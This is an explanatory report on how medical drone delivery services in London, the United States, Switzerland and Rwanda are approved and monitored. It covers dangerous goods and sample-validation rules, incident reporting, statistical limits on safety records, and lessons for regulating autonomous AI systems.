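Britain also approves medical drone flights case by case. Since October 2024, drones have carried blood samples between Guy's Hospital and St Thomas' Hospital, which are 2.1 kilometres apart in central London and belong to the same National Health Service (NHS) trust. Vans and motorcycle couriers used to carry them. The trial served surgery patients at high risk of complications from bleeding disorders, as the trust announced in *NHS blood samples to be delivered by drones in London first*.

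Apian, a logistics company founded by NHS doctors and former Google employees, organises the service and brings in drone companies to fly it, starting with Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company. Wing's head of policy describes a delivery in Nagle's *Unlocking advanced BVLOS operations to improve patient care in London*. Staff load the package onto a drone on the roof of Guy's. Two minutes later the drone lowers it onto the roof of St Thomas', where the laboratory can sign it in.

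### A reserved strip over the city

The service needed two permissions from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator. Apian had to apply for a change to the airspace, and the drone operator had to obtain an operational authorisation, which approves the flights themselves on the basis of a risk assessment. Each permission was a condition of the other, and Apian postponed the start twice while it tried to coordinate them. The first flight took place thirteen months after Apian's first formal meeting with the CAA. NATS, which runs air traffic control over London, dates the flight to 7 October 2024 in *Drones soar through London delivering NHS blood* (2024).

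The airspace change created a "temporary reserved area". The coordinates in Apian's *ACP-2023-061 London Health Bridge Trial Submission Pack* (2024) mark out a strip about 2.4 kilometres long and 350 metres wide, with a ceiling of 450 feet above sea level. It lies inside the London City control zone, where every crewed aircraft needs clearance from air traffic control. Other aircraft can still enter the strip by arrangement, but emergency and military aircraft are the only crewed aircraft with permission to fly so low there. The air ambulance service told Apian that it might have to land inside the strip at short notice, so Apian and NATS worked out a procedure for letting helicopters in.

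The CAA approved the trial on 29 August 2024, within these limits:

- six months of flights, on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m.;
- up to 10 round trips a day, with only one delivery in the air at a time;
- a maximum height of 400 feet above the ground, with normal cruising at 250 to 300 feet.

The CAA reasoned that crewed aircraft "very rarely operate at such low altitude" and was more worried about the risk on the ground. It described the area as one of the most densely populated in central London, with many tall buildings, and would not let flights begin until its drone specialists had accepted the operator's risk assessment. Outsiders can follow the reasoning on air risk much more easily than the reasoning on ground risk, because the airspace papers are mostly public but do not include the ground-risk assessment. Apian withheld the agreement with air traffic control, the controllers' instructions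 and the noise analysis from those papers as commercially confidential.

The UK Airprox Board, which examines near-collisions, suggested that the drones broadcast their position and keep 500 feet from other aircraft. Apian answered the comments it received but decided that neither the strip nor the procedures needed to change.

### What the trial found

In February 2025 the CAA extended the trial to a full year and raised the limit from 10 flights a day to 40, according to its *ACP-2023-061 Decision Letter* (2025). Apian's *ACP-2023-061 Interim Trial report* records no safety incidents and an average flight of less than two minutes, compared with about 30 minutes by road. The drone figure excludes the time spent packing the samples and carrying them to and from the roofs.

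Two other drone operators asked to use the strip and got permission, but no pilots of crewed aircraft asked. This fits the CAA's expectation that few aircraft would fly so low, but it means the procedure for letting a helicopter in was never used in a real emergency. Apian rated its aim of removing the need for separate airspace as "mostly achieved", allowing for the constraints of the trial. But every flight took place inside the reserved strip, and Apian itself concluded that such areas limit how far the service can grow.

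The clean safety record also covers few flight hours. Apian logged hundreds of sample deliveries on this route in two years, according to DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026). Even 1,000 round trips of four minutes would total only 67 hours. By the rule of three, 67 hours without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 22 hours.

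Apian received little public feedback, all of it positive. It quotes a resident who lived almost under the flight path and had been "completely unaware" of the drones. Apian took this as proof that the flights were unobtrusive, and they may well be. But the CAA had required Apian to tell nearby homes, schools, hospitals and places of worship about the trial, and this resident had apparently missed the notice.

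### From one route to several

The six-month trial became a small network.

| Route | Drone | Flights | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy's to St Thomas' | Wing, later Matternet's M2 | Since October 2024 | Blood samples |
| Nelson Health Centre to St George's Hospital, south-west London | Wing | Since February 2026 | Urgent laboratory samples |
| Great Ormond Street Hospital to The Doctors Laboratory | Matternet's M2 | Validation from July 2026, routine service by October | Children's laboratory samples |
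| Guy's and St Thomas' to the Blackfriars laboratory | Matternet's M2 | From autumn 2026 | Bone marrow samples first |

eVTOL Insights' *Apian and Wing Drones Now Delivering NHS Pathology Samples in Southwest London* is the source for the south-west London route. *Synnovis and Apian partner to advance drone and autonomous robotics*, an announcement from SYNLAB, the group behind the hospitals' laboratories, is the source for Blackfriars. By October 2026 Apian had counted more than 13,000 clinical items flown across London. It also claims that the first phase between Guy's and St Thomas' moved more than 6,000 samples at an average saving of 28%, but Apian sells the service, so it has an interest in that number.

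Matternet's M2 drone, which now flies between Guy's and St Thomas', came down twice in Zurich in 2019 and has since received an American type certificate. Matternet (2026) announced its first British flights on 24 April 2026, with deliveries in both directions. The M2 takes about four minutes per crossing, twice as long as Wing's drone.

The CAA's approvals are still temporary. The one for Guy's and St Thomas' runs until February 2027. Great Ormond Street's lasted six months from July 2026, so it too will need renewing early in 2027. Adding one laboratory required another application. In February 2026 Apian told the CAA that including Blackfriars would bring no new safety risks, and a CAA official asked it to explain that claim. Apian also proposed to consult other airspace users for two weeks. The official in charge of consultation said the normal starting point was six weeks and the minimum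 four, according to Apian's *Minutes of London Health Bridge* (2026).

*AirborneRF drone could cut London hospital courier from "hours to minutes"* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 4 December that a platform using mobile network data was awaiting regulators' approval to support hospital flights. In Scotland, NHS Grampian is working with the Scottish Ambulance Service to write guidance on medical drones, according to *NHS Grampian draws up drone ‘blueprint’ to boost remote and rural care* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

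### When a blood sample counts as dangerous goods

These aviation permissions do not settle whether the samples are safe to carry or fit to use afterwards. Separate dangerous goods rules protect people from the samples, and health rules protect patients by guarding the samples against damage in transit.

The dangerous goods rules for aircraft come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. They bind international flights, and countries are encouraged to apply them to domestic flights too. *How Do Dangerous Goods Regulations Apply to Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Grote, Cherrett and colleagues, 2021) worked out what the rules mean for medical drones. The rules covered "any aircraft" but did not mention drones, so drone operators had to apply instructions written for large cargo planes. The main categories are similar in Britain and the United States because both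 countries' rules derive from the same source.

| Cargo | Treatment under the air transport rules |
|---|---|
| Patient samples of lower infectious risk (Category B, number UN3373) | At most 1 litre of liquid in each inner container and 4 litres in the package |
| Samples that may contain a high-risk infection (Category A, UN2814) | 50 millilitres per package on passenger aircraft, 4 litres on cargo aircraft; the organisations involved need a security plan |
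| Patient samples very unlikely to contain a pathogen | Exempt if the packaging prevents leaks and carries the right label |
| Blood for transfusion, once checked for contaminants | Exempt |
| Organs and tissue for transplant | Exempt |
| Liquid chemotherapy drugs of the more toxic kind | At most 5 litres per package on passenger aircraft, 60 litres on cargo aircraft |
| Defibrillators with lithium-ion batteries | At most 5 kilograms per package on passenger aircraft, 35 on cargo aircraft |

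A bag of blood for transfusion therefore faces fewer transport restrictions than a small sample tube going to a laboratory. The blood bank has already screened the bag, whereas the laboratory may be testing the tube because the patient might have an infection. The exemption does not depend on how fragile the blood is.

The quantity limits hardly matter for small drones, since an M2 carries about 2 kilograms. The classification's other requirements, including packing, paperwork and training, are more awkward. Using dry ice to keep samples cold, as some senders do, can add to these requirements because dry ice is also on the dangerous goods list.

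In Britain, a drone operator needs approval to carry dangerous goods in addition to its operational authorisation, according to the CAA's *Carrying goods and dropping articles*. The sender must identify and classify the goods, and the operator must inspect the package and its documents before accepting them. Under the CAA's *CAP2555* (2023), the authority's dangerous goods inspectors judge each application for categories beyond ordinary samples case by case.

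Drones differ most from cargo planes in a crash. A package falling 90 metres from a drone's cruising height would, without air resistance, hit the ground at about 150 kilometres an hour. Drone rules that took effect in 2021 suggested a "crash protected container" as one way to stop a leak but set no standard for one, according to Unmanned Airspace. The CAA then ran a project to write the first test procedure for such containers.

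This system probably cannot cope with many flights. Grote (2026) analysed more than 44,000 safety data sheets and found that about 10% of medicines count as dangerous goods. He also helped develop a medical carrier to meet the rules, and concluded that proving compliance takes too much work to keep pace with the growth the industry forecasts. A pharmacy that wanted to send any medicine it stocks would have to separate the dangerous goods from the rest before each flight, or get approval to send them all.

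### Is a drone just another courier?

Most of the health rules do not depend on the vehicle. A pharmacy director who wanted to send medicines by drone told Chemist+Druggist that, according to his lawyer, medicines law allowed autonomous delivery as long as the pharmacy made sure that the medicine arrived undamaged and had stayed at the right temperature. That is second-hand legal advice from someone with a commercial interest, but it agrees with the British guidelines on good distribution practice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which issues them, is concerned with the quality and stability of the medicine.

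Rules written for couriers in vans need some adapting for drones, though. NHS Lothian's *The transport of medicines* (2024), the policy of the health board for the Edinburgh area, requires couriers to show identification, sign for the medicines they collect and carry no passengers. A drone carries no passengers, but it cannot show identification or sign. The signature is there to maintain chain of custody, a record of who had the medicine at each moment, which software can also keep. In London, 65 NHS employees were authorised by May 2025 to use Apian's ordering platform, which Apian connected to the hospitals' patient records and laboratory systems. MobiHealthNews' *NHS Partners with Alphabet's Wing, Apian for drone blood sample delivery* reports that the company also promised temperature management and tracking.

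NHS Lothian also allows couriers to move medicines between hospitals only when no hospital transport is available. If the board classed a contracted drone service as a courier, a hospital van would take priority even when the drone was faster.

Drone operators and couriers differ in what they have to prove. Grote and colleagues point out that a drone operator has to demonstrate that flight conditions do not harm a medicine. Drones vibrate differently from vans, and their cargo may be exposed to colder or warmer air. As late as 2019, Royall and Courtney noted in *Medicine delivery by drone* that few studies had looked at how these conditions affect drug stability.

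Laboratories have asked for similar proof, one kind of test at a time. Before live deliveries began in London, the NHS ran validation tests and approved five categories:

- routine blood clotting tests;
- specialist clotting tests;
- biochemistry;
- specialist chemistry, here the level of tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system;
- specialist blood-cell tests.

Apian wants to add more, and Great Ormond Street went through its own validation period before its clinical and scientific leads approved a routine service. So the health authorities mainly asked whether the product arrived unchanged, as they would for a van, but they did not assume that it did. In London, the hospitals and their laboratories checked this, since the CAA examined the flight and the danger from the cargo.

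A drone that passes every test may still not be needed. In 2022 a trial flew chemotherapy drugs from Portsmouth to St Mary's Hospital on the Isle of Wight, whose own sterile pharmacy had closed the year before. Taxis and a hovercraft normally carried the drugs. *Transporting aseptic medicines by drone* (2024), from the British university research project E-Drone, found no evidence of an existing need to fly chemotherapy in Britain. It suggested that hospitals could save money and cut emissions by using other products or by adding the drugs to transport that was already scheduled.

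### How to tell whether a flight has damaged blood

Shaking or heat in transit can burst red blood cells, which then leak haemoglobin and potassium into the surrounding fluid. In a sample, this can make a patient's normal potassium level look dangerously high. If the blood is for transfusion, the patient receives fewer working cells and more waste products. Rough handling can also activate platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, and spoil a clotting test.

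In 2017, researchers at Johns Hopkins University made the best-known early flight, carrying human blood samples 161 miles across the Arizona desert in three hours. The onboard cooling system kept the samples at their target temperature, according to TechSpot. The flight is good evidence that the cooling works, because the desert is hot, but weaker evidence about vibration, which can burst blood cells even when a sample stays cool.

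To test for that, researchers need to take two tubes from the same person at the same moment, fly one, keep the other on the ground and run the same tests on both. Both tubes should be kept at the same temperature, with a logger beside each, because otherwise a warm laboratory shelf, rather than the drone, might cause a difference in the results. For transfusion blood, researchers can split or match the bags and compare the amount of free haemoglobin.

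Sample size matters as much as design. If none of 60 flown samples showed damage, the rule of three would still allow a damage rate of up to 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 undamaged samples. London's 6,000 samples would lower it to one in 2,000 at best, because several travelled in each canister and so were not independent tests. Even that assumes the laboratories checked every tube for damage and found none. Badly damaged samples are easy to spot because leaked haemoglobin colours the fluid. It is much harder to notice that a potassium result is off by a few per cent, because a routine delivery has no matching unflown sample for comparison. A modest number of matched pairs can therefore reveal more about small errors than thousands of routine samples.

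Apian reports that it validated the transport of blood by drone with NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies blood to English hospitals, and lists the work as peer-reviewed research. Apian's *London Health Bridge Synlab Expansion* (2026) also mentions a flight of blood packs in Northumberland with the same partner, the first in Britain beyond line of sight. Carrying blood for transfusion is more demanding than carrying samples, because a damaged unit cannot be taken back once a patient has received it. A laboratory can reject a sample spoiled in flight and ask for another, although this takes time and means a second needle for the patient.

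Results from one drone also do not carry over fully to another. Wing's aircraft flew for two minutes and lowered its package to the roof, while the M2 flies for four minutes and has a different airframe. Many clinical tests will not be sensitive to these differences, but clotting tests, which mattered most to the first London patients, are among those a laboratory would have most reason to repeat.

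### Whole blood at the roadside in Florida

In August 2026 Hillsborough County, the area around Tampa, was planning to send whole blood by drone to the scenes of serious injuries. The service would cover 70 square miles and deliver in under three minutes on average, according to *Fla. fire department plans drone delivery of whole blood to trauma scenes* (Roebuck, 2026). Whole blood contains the red cells, plasma and platelets that blood banks usually separate. Ambulance services find it hard to supply, and speakers at an American conference a month earlier discussed drones as one solution, according to *Could drones solve EMS's whole blood logistics problem?* (Hatt, 2026).

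The three-minute target is ambitious. If the area were a circle with one base in the middle, its radius would be 4.7 miles, and the average scene would be about 3.1 miles away. A drone would have to average 63 miles an hour, including the climb and the delivery. The M2 is limited to 45 in the United States, and at that speed one base could meet the target over only about 36 square miles, so the county would need a faster drone or a second base.

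The aviation approval would differ from those in London and Rwanda, where the regulator knew every destination in advance. A county cannot know where cars will crash, so the regulator would have to approve a whole area and rely on software to choose a safe route and delivery point within seconds, near power lines, traffic and onlookers. An air ambulance may be landing at the same scene, so the dispatcher would need a way to hold the drone back.

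The permission needed would depend on who flies. The fire department might be able to carry its own blood under a Part 107 waiver, as Novant Health did in 2020, while a company flying for it would normally need a Part 135 certificate. The proposed Part 108 would end the waiver route, but it would suit the plan better in one respect, because the FAA would approve whole areas of operation.

Transport rules would add little, since screened blood for transfusion is generally exempt. The harder approvals would be medical. When a drone drops blood at a hospital, laboratory staff can check the bag before anyone uses it. At the roadside, a paramedic might hang it within a minute of its arrival. The blood supplier and the doctors responsible for the ambulance service would have to settle several things before the first launch:

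- which paramedics may give blood, to which patients and on whose authority;
- how long a unit may stay in the drone, and how warm it may get;
- how the paramedic can see at a glance that the unit stayed within those limits;
- whether an unused unit may return to stock, or must go to waste after one flight.

The last decision could determine how much time the service saves and how much blood it wastes. A dispatcher who sends blood at the first report of a bad crash will save minutes, but will often send it to people who don't need it. If every such unit goes to waste, the county will have to either launch later and give up part of the three minutes, or keep wasting donated blood that a hospital could have given to someone else.

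## What operators must report and what the safety record shows

An aviation authority sees almost none of the flights it approves, so once a delivery service is running, it depends mostly on the company to report when a drone strays, crashes or hurts somebody. Some of these reports are compulsory. Pilots and engineers can also report mistakes voluntarily and in confidence, and an independent body investigates some crashes.

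### What American operators must report

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under the FAA's Part 107 rule, which has a narrow reporting requirement. Under *Safety event reporting* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the remote pilot has ten calendar days to tell the FAA about a flight that seriously injured someone, made anyone lose consciousness or did more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A crash that harms nobody and destroys only the drone does not have to be reported, however expensive the drone was.

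Companies that carry other people's goods for pay fly outside Part 107. They report under the conditions of their exemptions, the air carrier rules and a regulation of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the operator to notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or any listed serious incident, including a flight control failure, a fire or collision in flight, the loss of part of a propeller blade and damage of more than $25,000 to other property. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after an incident only if the NTSB asks for one.

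A drone flight counts as an accident if somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, such as a broken leg or one that requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Substantial damage to the drone also makes the flight an accident, but only if the drone has an airworthiness certificate.

Until 2022, damage to a drone counted as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds. NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) explains that lighter drones were by then flying beyond line of sight and over populated areas. The new test depends on whether the drone has an airworthiness certificate, so it covers a certified M2, which weighs 29 pounds. But most American delivery drones fly under exemptions from that certificate. A company with a certified drone can therefore have more recorded accidents than a company that had the same crashes under an exemption.

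The Zurich crash of May 2019 hurt nobody and damaged only the drone. Under today's American rules, it would count as an accident if the drone had an airworthiness certificate. If the drone flew under an exemption, the operator would have to decide whether software that stops four working motors is a "flight control system malfunction or failure". It almost certainly is, but the operator would be the first to interpret the phrase. Investigators never found one of the propeller blades. If it came off in the air, the operator might also have had to call the NTSB.

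### Reports on smaller failures

The FAA collects some of the information these rules don't cover. It can require reports from operators with a section 44807 exemption, a Part 135 certificate or a riskier kind of Part 107 waiver as a condition of their approval. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2024 filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, describes monthly reports covering every operational, training and check flight. Operators report totals for each drone or approval rather than individual flights.

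A second form covers faults that fall short of an accident but forced the drone or crew to respond, or took the drone outside its limits. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* lists them, including:

- leaving the planned route or the programmed boundary;
- landing outside the designated area;
- losing the control link or the satellite signal for long enough to trigger an emergency response;
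- a parachute or flight termination system that fails, or that opens unexpectedly;
- a fault in the mechanism that releases the cargo.

The 2019 accident over Lake Zurich would have fitted at least three of these descriptions. Operators also report on the form what caused the failure and, for some faults, what they have changed since.

In its filing, the FAA expected about 15 organisations to send five anomaly reports each per year, or 75 in all. It had lowered its estimate of the paperwork partly because it had received fewer responses than expected in the previous two years. Five reports a year is very few for a company making hundreds of flights a day. Either the drones rarely lose a link or land in the wrong place, or operators interpret the form narrowly. Operators may also be sending some reports to a confidential system run by NASA, which the FAA allows as an alternative.

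The FAA plans to use data to focus its staff on complex and higher-risk operations by 2030. The quality of the reporting will limit how well this works.

Part 135 carriers must also report mechanical failures within 96 hours, a deadline that FAA (2024) proposed applying to another group of aircraft operators. In December 2025, Zipline asked to stop filing some of its mechanical reports, which are likely to reveal a weak part before it brings down a drone over a town.

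### Europe, Britain and Rwanda

European deadlines are shorter. Regulation 376/2014, the European Union's general law on reporting aviation occurrences, gives people and companies 72 hours to report an event after they learn of it. Reports go to the national aviation authority, either directly or through the company. The law covers events that endangered an aircraft or a person, or could have done so if left uncorrected. It exempts drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, unless the event killed or seriously injured somebody or involved a crewed aircraft. Switzerland applies the same regulation under its aviation agreement with the EU, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

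Authorities in these countries publish totals and anonymised summaries of the reports, but keep the details in a database closed to the general public. The regulation also restricts the use of a report against the person who made it, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

The crew or operator must report accidents separately and without delay to the national investigation body, which publishes a report if it investigates. In Britain this is the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, whose bulletins also include brief entries on drone accidents it records without a full investigation.

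Rwanda, like the United States, is party to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 13 to the Convention covers drones that hold a design or operational approval, and it counts the destruction of such a drone as an accident even if nobody is injured. The state where the accident happens is supposed to investigate. On paper, these rules cover more events than the American ones. In practice, Zipline and the Rwandan regulator seem to share much of their data directly with each other, which helps the regulator but doesn't inform the public about how often the drones crash.

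### Why investigators do not assign blame

The STSB opens its report on the May 2019 crash by stating that an investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and that blame and liability are "expressly no concern" of it. The board takes this principle from Annex 13 and Swiss aviation law.

The main reason is that an investigator needs the operator's flight logs, software settings and candid explanations, and a company that expects the investigator to find it liable has reason to hand over as little as possible. Matternet told the STSB why it had left out one of the drone's three motion sensors. A company defending itself in court might have been less forthcoming.

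Investigators also tend to end an inquiry too early when they focus on blame. Once they have found the person who chose the wrong setting, they may not ask why the software could compare only two sensors.

Independence from the regulator also matters because FOCA had tested the M2's parachute system and approved the flights, so it would have been judging its own work if it had run the inquiry. The STSB could put on record that the design review had missed the weak point, and FOCA had to reply in writing.

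The separation has drawbacks. Anyone injured by a drone would still have to go to court or to the regulator for compensation or a penalty, and might wait years for an official account of the cause. An investigation board can only recommend changes, and FOCA turned down one of the STSB's recommendations. The STSB can also choose whether to investigate many drone crashes, so a crash in an empty field may never be investigated. It opened the May 2019 case because it saw significant potential for prevention and because the crash had endangered people on the ground.

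Confidential voluntary reporting applies the same reasoning to smaller events. In the United States, pilots can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that reports don't go directly to the FAA, which can punish pilots. NASA removes the names and publishes a selection. One set of 50 reports includes one from a Part 107 pilot whose drone suddenly climbed above 400 feet at the start of an automated flight, and one from a government pilot who lost control of a drone that came down in a tree. These reports help identify kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how often failures happen because nobody knows what fraction of events people report.

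The FAA may use compulsory Part 107 reports to investigate violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026), a privacy assessment. It may also pass information to law enforcement agencies. By contrast, the FAA promises not to use anomaly reports to punish operators. A pilot who reports that a drone did $600 of damage to a car therefore risks a penalty, even though nobody else may know about the flight. The FAA can hardly promise immunity to everyone who injures a bystander, and failing to report is itself a violation. But pilots who fear a penalty will probably report less than the rule requires, and the FAA has no easy way to measure how much less.

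### Zipline's 2.3 million deliveries

Zipline has by far the longest record of any company that flies medical supplies. In May 2026 it told an international aviation meeting that it had made more than 2.3 million commercial deliveries and flown more than 130 million miles with no injuries or deaths. It was making about 3,000 deliveries a day.

By the rule of three, the upper limits on the injury rate at 95% confidence are:

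3 ÷ 2,300,000 ≈ 1.3 injuries per million flights

3 ÷ 130,000,000 ≈ 2.3 injuries per 100 million miles

The true rates could be far lower. The evidence is strong by industry standards, since the London and Zurich services had flown at most a few hundred hours when their regulators had to judge them.

Zipline has not yet flown quite enough to demonstrate that it meets SORA's target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Its fixed-wing drone flies at about 60 miles an hour, so 130 million miles is roughly 2.2 million flight hours. With no deaths in that time, the upper limit on the death rate is about 1.4 per million hours. Zipline would need about 3 million hours without a death to demonstrate that it meets the target. At 3,000 deliveries a day, it could get there within a year if its average flight length stays the same.

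They probably won't, because the company is growing in American suburbs, where flights are short. The record is an average over very different places. Of the 2.3 million flights, about 350,000 belong to the newer urban and suburban service, whose drones serve customers within about 10 miles. Even if every one of those flights had gone 10 miles out and 10 back, they would add up to 7 million miles, about 5% of the total. The limits for that service alone are much weaker:

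| | Flights | Upper limit per million flights | Miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 2.3 million | 1.3 | 130 million | 2.3 |
| Urban and suburban service | 350,000 | 8.6 | 7 million at most | 43 or more |

Most of the other flights crossed rural land, where a falling drone is less likely to hit anyone. The second row is more relevant to a resident of Dallas.

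The figures also come from Zipline, which has an interest in a good safety record and did not define an injury in its presentation. A serious injury would be hard to hide because the victim or a hospital would probably speak up, but Zipline's head office might never hear about a cut or a bruise. The presentation gives the same number for deliveries and flights, so it probably leaves out test and training flights, where new faults tend to appear. It also combines ten years of flights with changing aircraft and software, and Zipline has the least experience with its newest drones and with having one pilot watch 100 of them.

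### How many crashes can hide behind zero injuries

Injury counts are a poor measure of how often drones crash. Suppose a crashing drone endangers 65 square metres, SORA's figure for an aircraft of up to 3 metres, and the area below has 500 people per square kilometre, 90% of them indoors. Drones would then hit about one person per 300 crashes on average. A fleet could crash about 900 times over 2.2 million hours, or once every 2,400 hours, and still have a 5% chance of hitting nobody.

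These are illustrative assumptions, and Zipline's actual number may be a small fraction of 900. A fleet without parachutes that lost control once every 1,000 hours, the SAIL III limit, would have done so about 2,200 times and hit about seven people if it flew over land with 500 people per square kilometre. Zipline's drones must be more reliable than that, or their parachutes must work well, or the land below must be less densely populated. Its injury record does not show which of these explanations apply.

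Injury counts also leave out failed deliveries and near misses with other aircraft, although a collision with a helicopter could kill several people. Turning a drone back in a storm may be safer for the people under its route, but the patient waiting for blood does not receive it. A total of completed deliveries leaves out these flights too.

### Whether an outsider could calculate a failure rate

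Calculating a drone type's failure rate requires knowing how many times that type failed and how many hours it flew. American authorities hold a good deal of data on both, but the public cannot combine the two.

The Part 107 reports are the least suitable. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists the drone's make, model and registration number as optional on the form, so even FAA analysts cannot always tell which drone was involved. The pilot gives the city, state and postcode of the event but no flight hours. An FAA district office receives the report, and investigators record the case in the agency's accident database if they think it belongs there. The FAA destroys the original three years after the investigation closes. Nobody can correct a report after sending it.

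The NTSB publishes its investigations, but its definition of an accident excludes many delivery drone crashes. If an American delivery company's exempt drone had crashed and been destroyed in 2025 or 2026 without hurting anyone, this would not have counted as an accident, and the operator would have had to notify the board only if the crash matched the board's list of serious incidents. An absence of delivery drones from the accident statistics is therefore weak evidence that they seldom crash.

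The best data are in the monthly flight reports and the anomaly reports. The FAA has used them to calculate the rate of abnormal events, which is the figure an outsider would want. It shares the raw data with few people even inside the agency, and it removes the operators' names before other FAA offices see the data. In one part of its 2024 filing, the FAA expects some of the information to reach the public, for example through reports to Congress, but in another part it rules out publishing the results. Anyone can request the records under the freedom of information law, but the companies may first mark parts of them as confidential.

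The FAA has a reasonable motive for confidentiality, because companies report more freely when competitors and journalists can't see their reports. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. Only seven drone operators were certified as air carriers by 2025, so readers could easily guess which one had flown the most hours. But the agency could publish a single combined rate, with the total hours, without singling out any company. In crewed aviation, the public can look up accidents by airline, and airlines still report.

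Outsiders could roughly estimate the rate of loss of control only in Switzerland, at one per 200 hours. The estimate relied on an independent investigator and information shared by a customer, and it covers a drone that Matternet has since modified.

Part 108 would improve the data that the FAA receives. Under the proposed rule, as the FAA summarises it, operators would report the total flight hours of each drone along with its make, model and registration number. They would also report:

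- unplanned and precautionary landings;
- losses of control or communication;
- malfunctions that take a drone into unauthorised areas;
- failures of an automated data service;
- security breaches, including unauthorised access to facilities, networks or data;
- any flight that does more than $500 of damage.

Operators would have to keep their own records of every flight's path, altitude and duration, and of any mechanical problem.

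With flight hours and unplanned landings for every drone, the FAA could calculate each model's failure rate and check whether it changed after a software update. Its summary of the proposal includes no plan to publish these rates. If the agency did publish them, it would have to count precautionary landings separately from losses of control, or cautious companies would look worse than careless ones.

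## Which approval practices could be used for other autonomous AI systems

Most of the practices that regulators used to approve medical drones are not specific to aircraft or medical cargo. Car regulators, health regulators and some American states already apply several of them to other autonomous software. Each practice works only under certain conditions, and drones meet most of those conditions more easily than other systems do.

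### What each practice needs

A concept of operations is useful only if the operator knows the system's uses in advance and something restricts the system to them. Without enforcement, the document only describes the operator's intentions. Matternet drew its Zurich route on a map, and software ended the flight if the drone strayed more than 100 metres sideways.

Scaling the evidence to the risk requires estimating the harm a failure would cause before one happens. SORA bases this estimate on the drone's size and speed and on a population map. The authority also needs staff who can check the estimate, because a low score saves the applicant money.

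Testing the whole system means the regulator does not need to understand every part, which suited small drones with many bought-in components. But the version tested must be the same as the version in service, the tests must resemble the real work, and there must be enough tests to support the company's claimed failure rate.

Zipline's limit at Pea Ridge, Arkansas, rose from 20 deliveries a day to 400 within four years. Loosening limits this way is reasonable if early mistakes are small and visible, and if the early data are relevant to the next stage. A year of 20 flights a day provides good evidence about motors but little about how one pilot would cope with 100 drones in a storm. The regulator must also be able to tighten a limit again, as FOCA did when it cut the M2's top speed after the second crash.

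An automatic fallback needs a safe state to reach and a trigger that doesn't misfire. A drone can usually reach a fairly safe state by landing under a parachute, but in both Zurich crashes the trigger shut off working motors. Some systems have no such state. Software that controls an insulin pump cannot safely switch the pump off, because the patient still needs insulin.

An agreed process for changes has to sort them by their possible effects rather than their size. A single number in a configuration file set the choice of motion sensors that contributed to the May 2019 crash. The company therefore needs tests it can repeat after every change, and the regulator has to agree beforehand which results will trigger a full review.

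Incident reporting needs a definition of "incident" that includes near misses, a count of hours or uses for calculating incident rates, and some protection for people who report. American drone operators report their flight hours to the FAA, but the public cannot see them.

Independent investigators need automatic records and legal access to them, and they must have had no part in the original approval. In Zurich, the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board met this last condition because a different agency, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation, had approved the flights.

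### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation regulators normally trust software because engineers can trace it. Under the DO-178C standard, developers write down what a program must do, link the code to those requirements and test it against them. A neural network can't be traced in this way because training adjusts its many numerical settings, and no engineer can point to the ones that recognise a helicopter.

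The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. The agency's *Technical Discipline*, which describes the work of its chief adviser on machine learning, states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Testing alone cannot show that a large aircraft is safe enough. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a company would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, or about 342,000 years of continuous flying. A SAIL III drone needs only 3,000 hours, so testing can provide much more of the evidence that it is safe.

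Small drones are a sensible place to begin. The FAA called them "ideal vehicles and operations to gain early experience" with AI, according to Unmanned Airspace. The agency had already accepted the machine-learning models that Zipline's drones use to detect other aircraft by sound, in 2023, after test encounters with real planes.

The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Whole-system testing suits only learned AI. If Zipline's models kept changing after approval, the results of the test encounters would soon no longer apply to the system in use.

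European regulators have said more about what should replace the tracing of code. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation chiefs, EASA (2026) explains that an applicant should show that its system works safely within a declared operational domain. For a camera that looks for helicopters, this domain might be daylight, clear air and a certain range of heights. The applicant also has to explain how it selected and labelled the training data and whether the data represent that domain. After approval, the operator watches for "data drift", in which conditions in service come to differ from the training data, as they would if a camera trained over summer fields had to work over snow.

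The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification if somebody independently checks everything it produces. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. This question would have been useful in Zurich, where the flight director could do nothing once the parachute opened.

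EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels: level 0 software only processes information, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to bring aviation into line with the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover only levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

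Level 3 appears in a concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026. One pilot supervising 100 drones is closer to level 3 than to level 2. A European company that wanted to use machine-learning software to steer such a fleet would have draft guidance but no rule.

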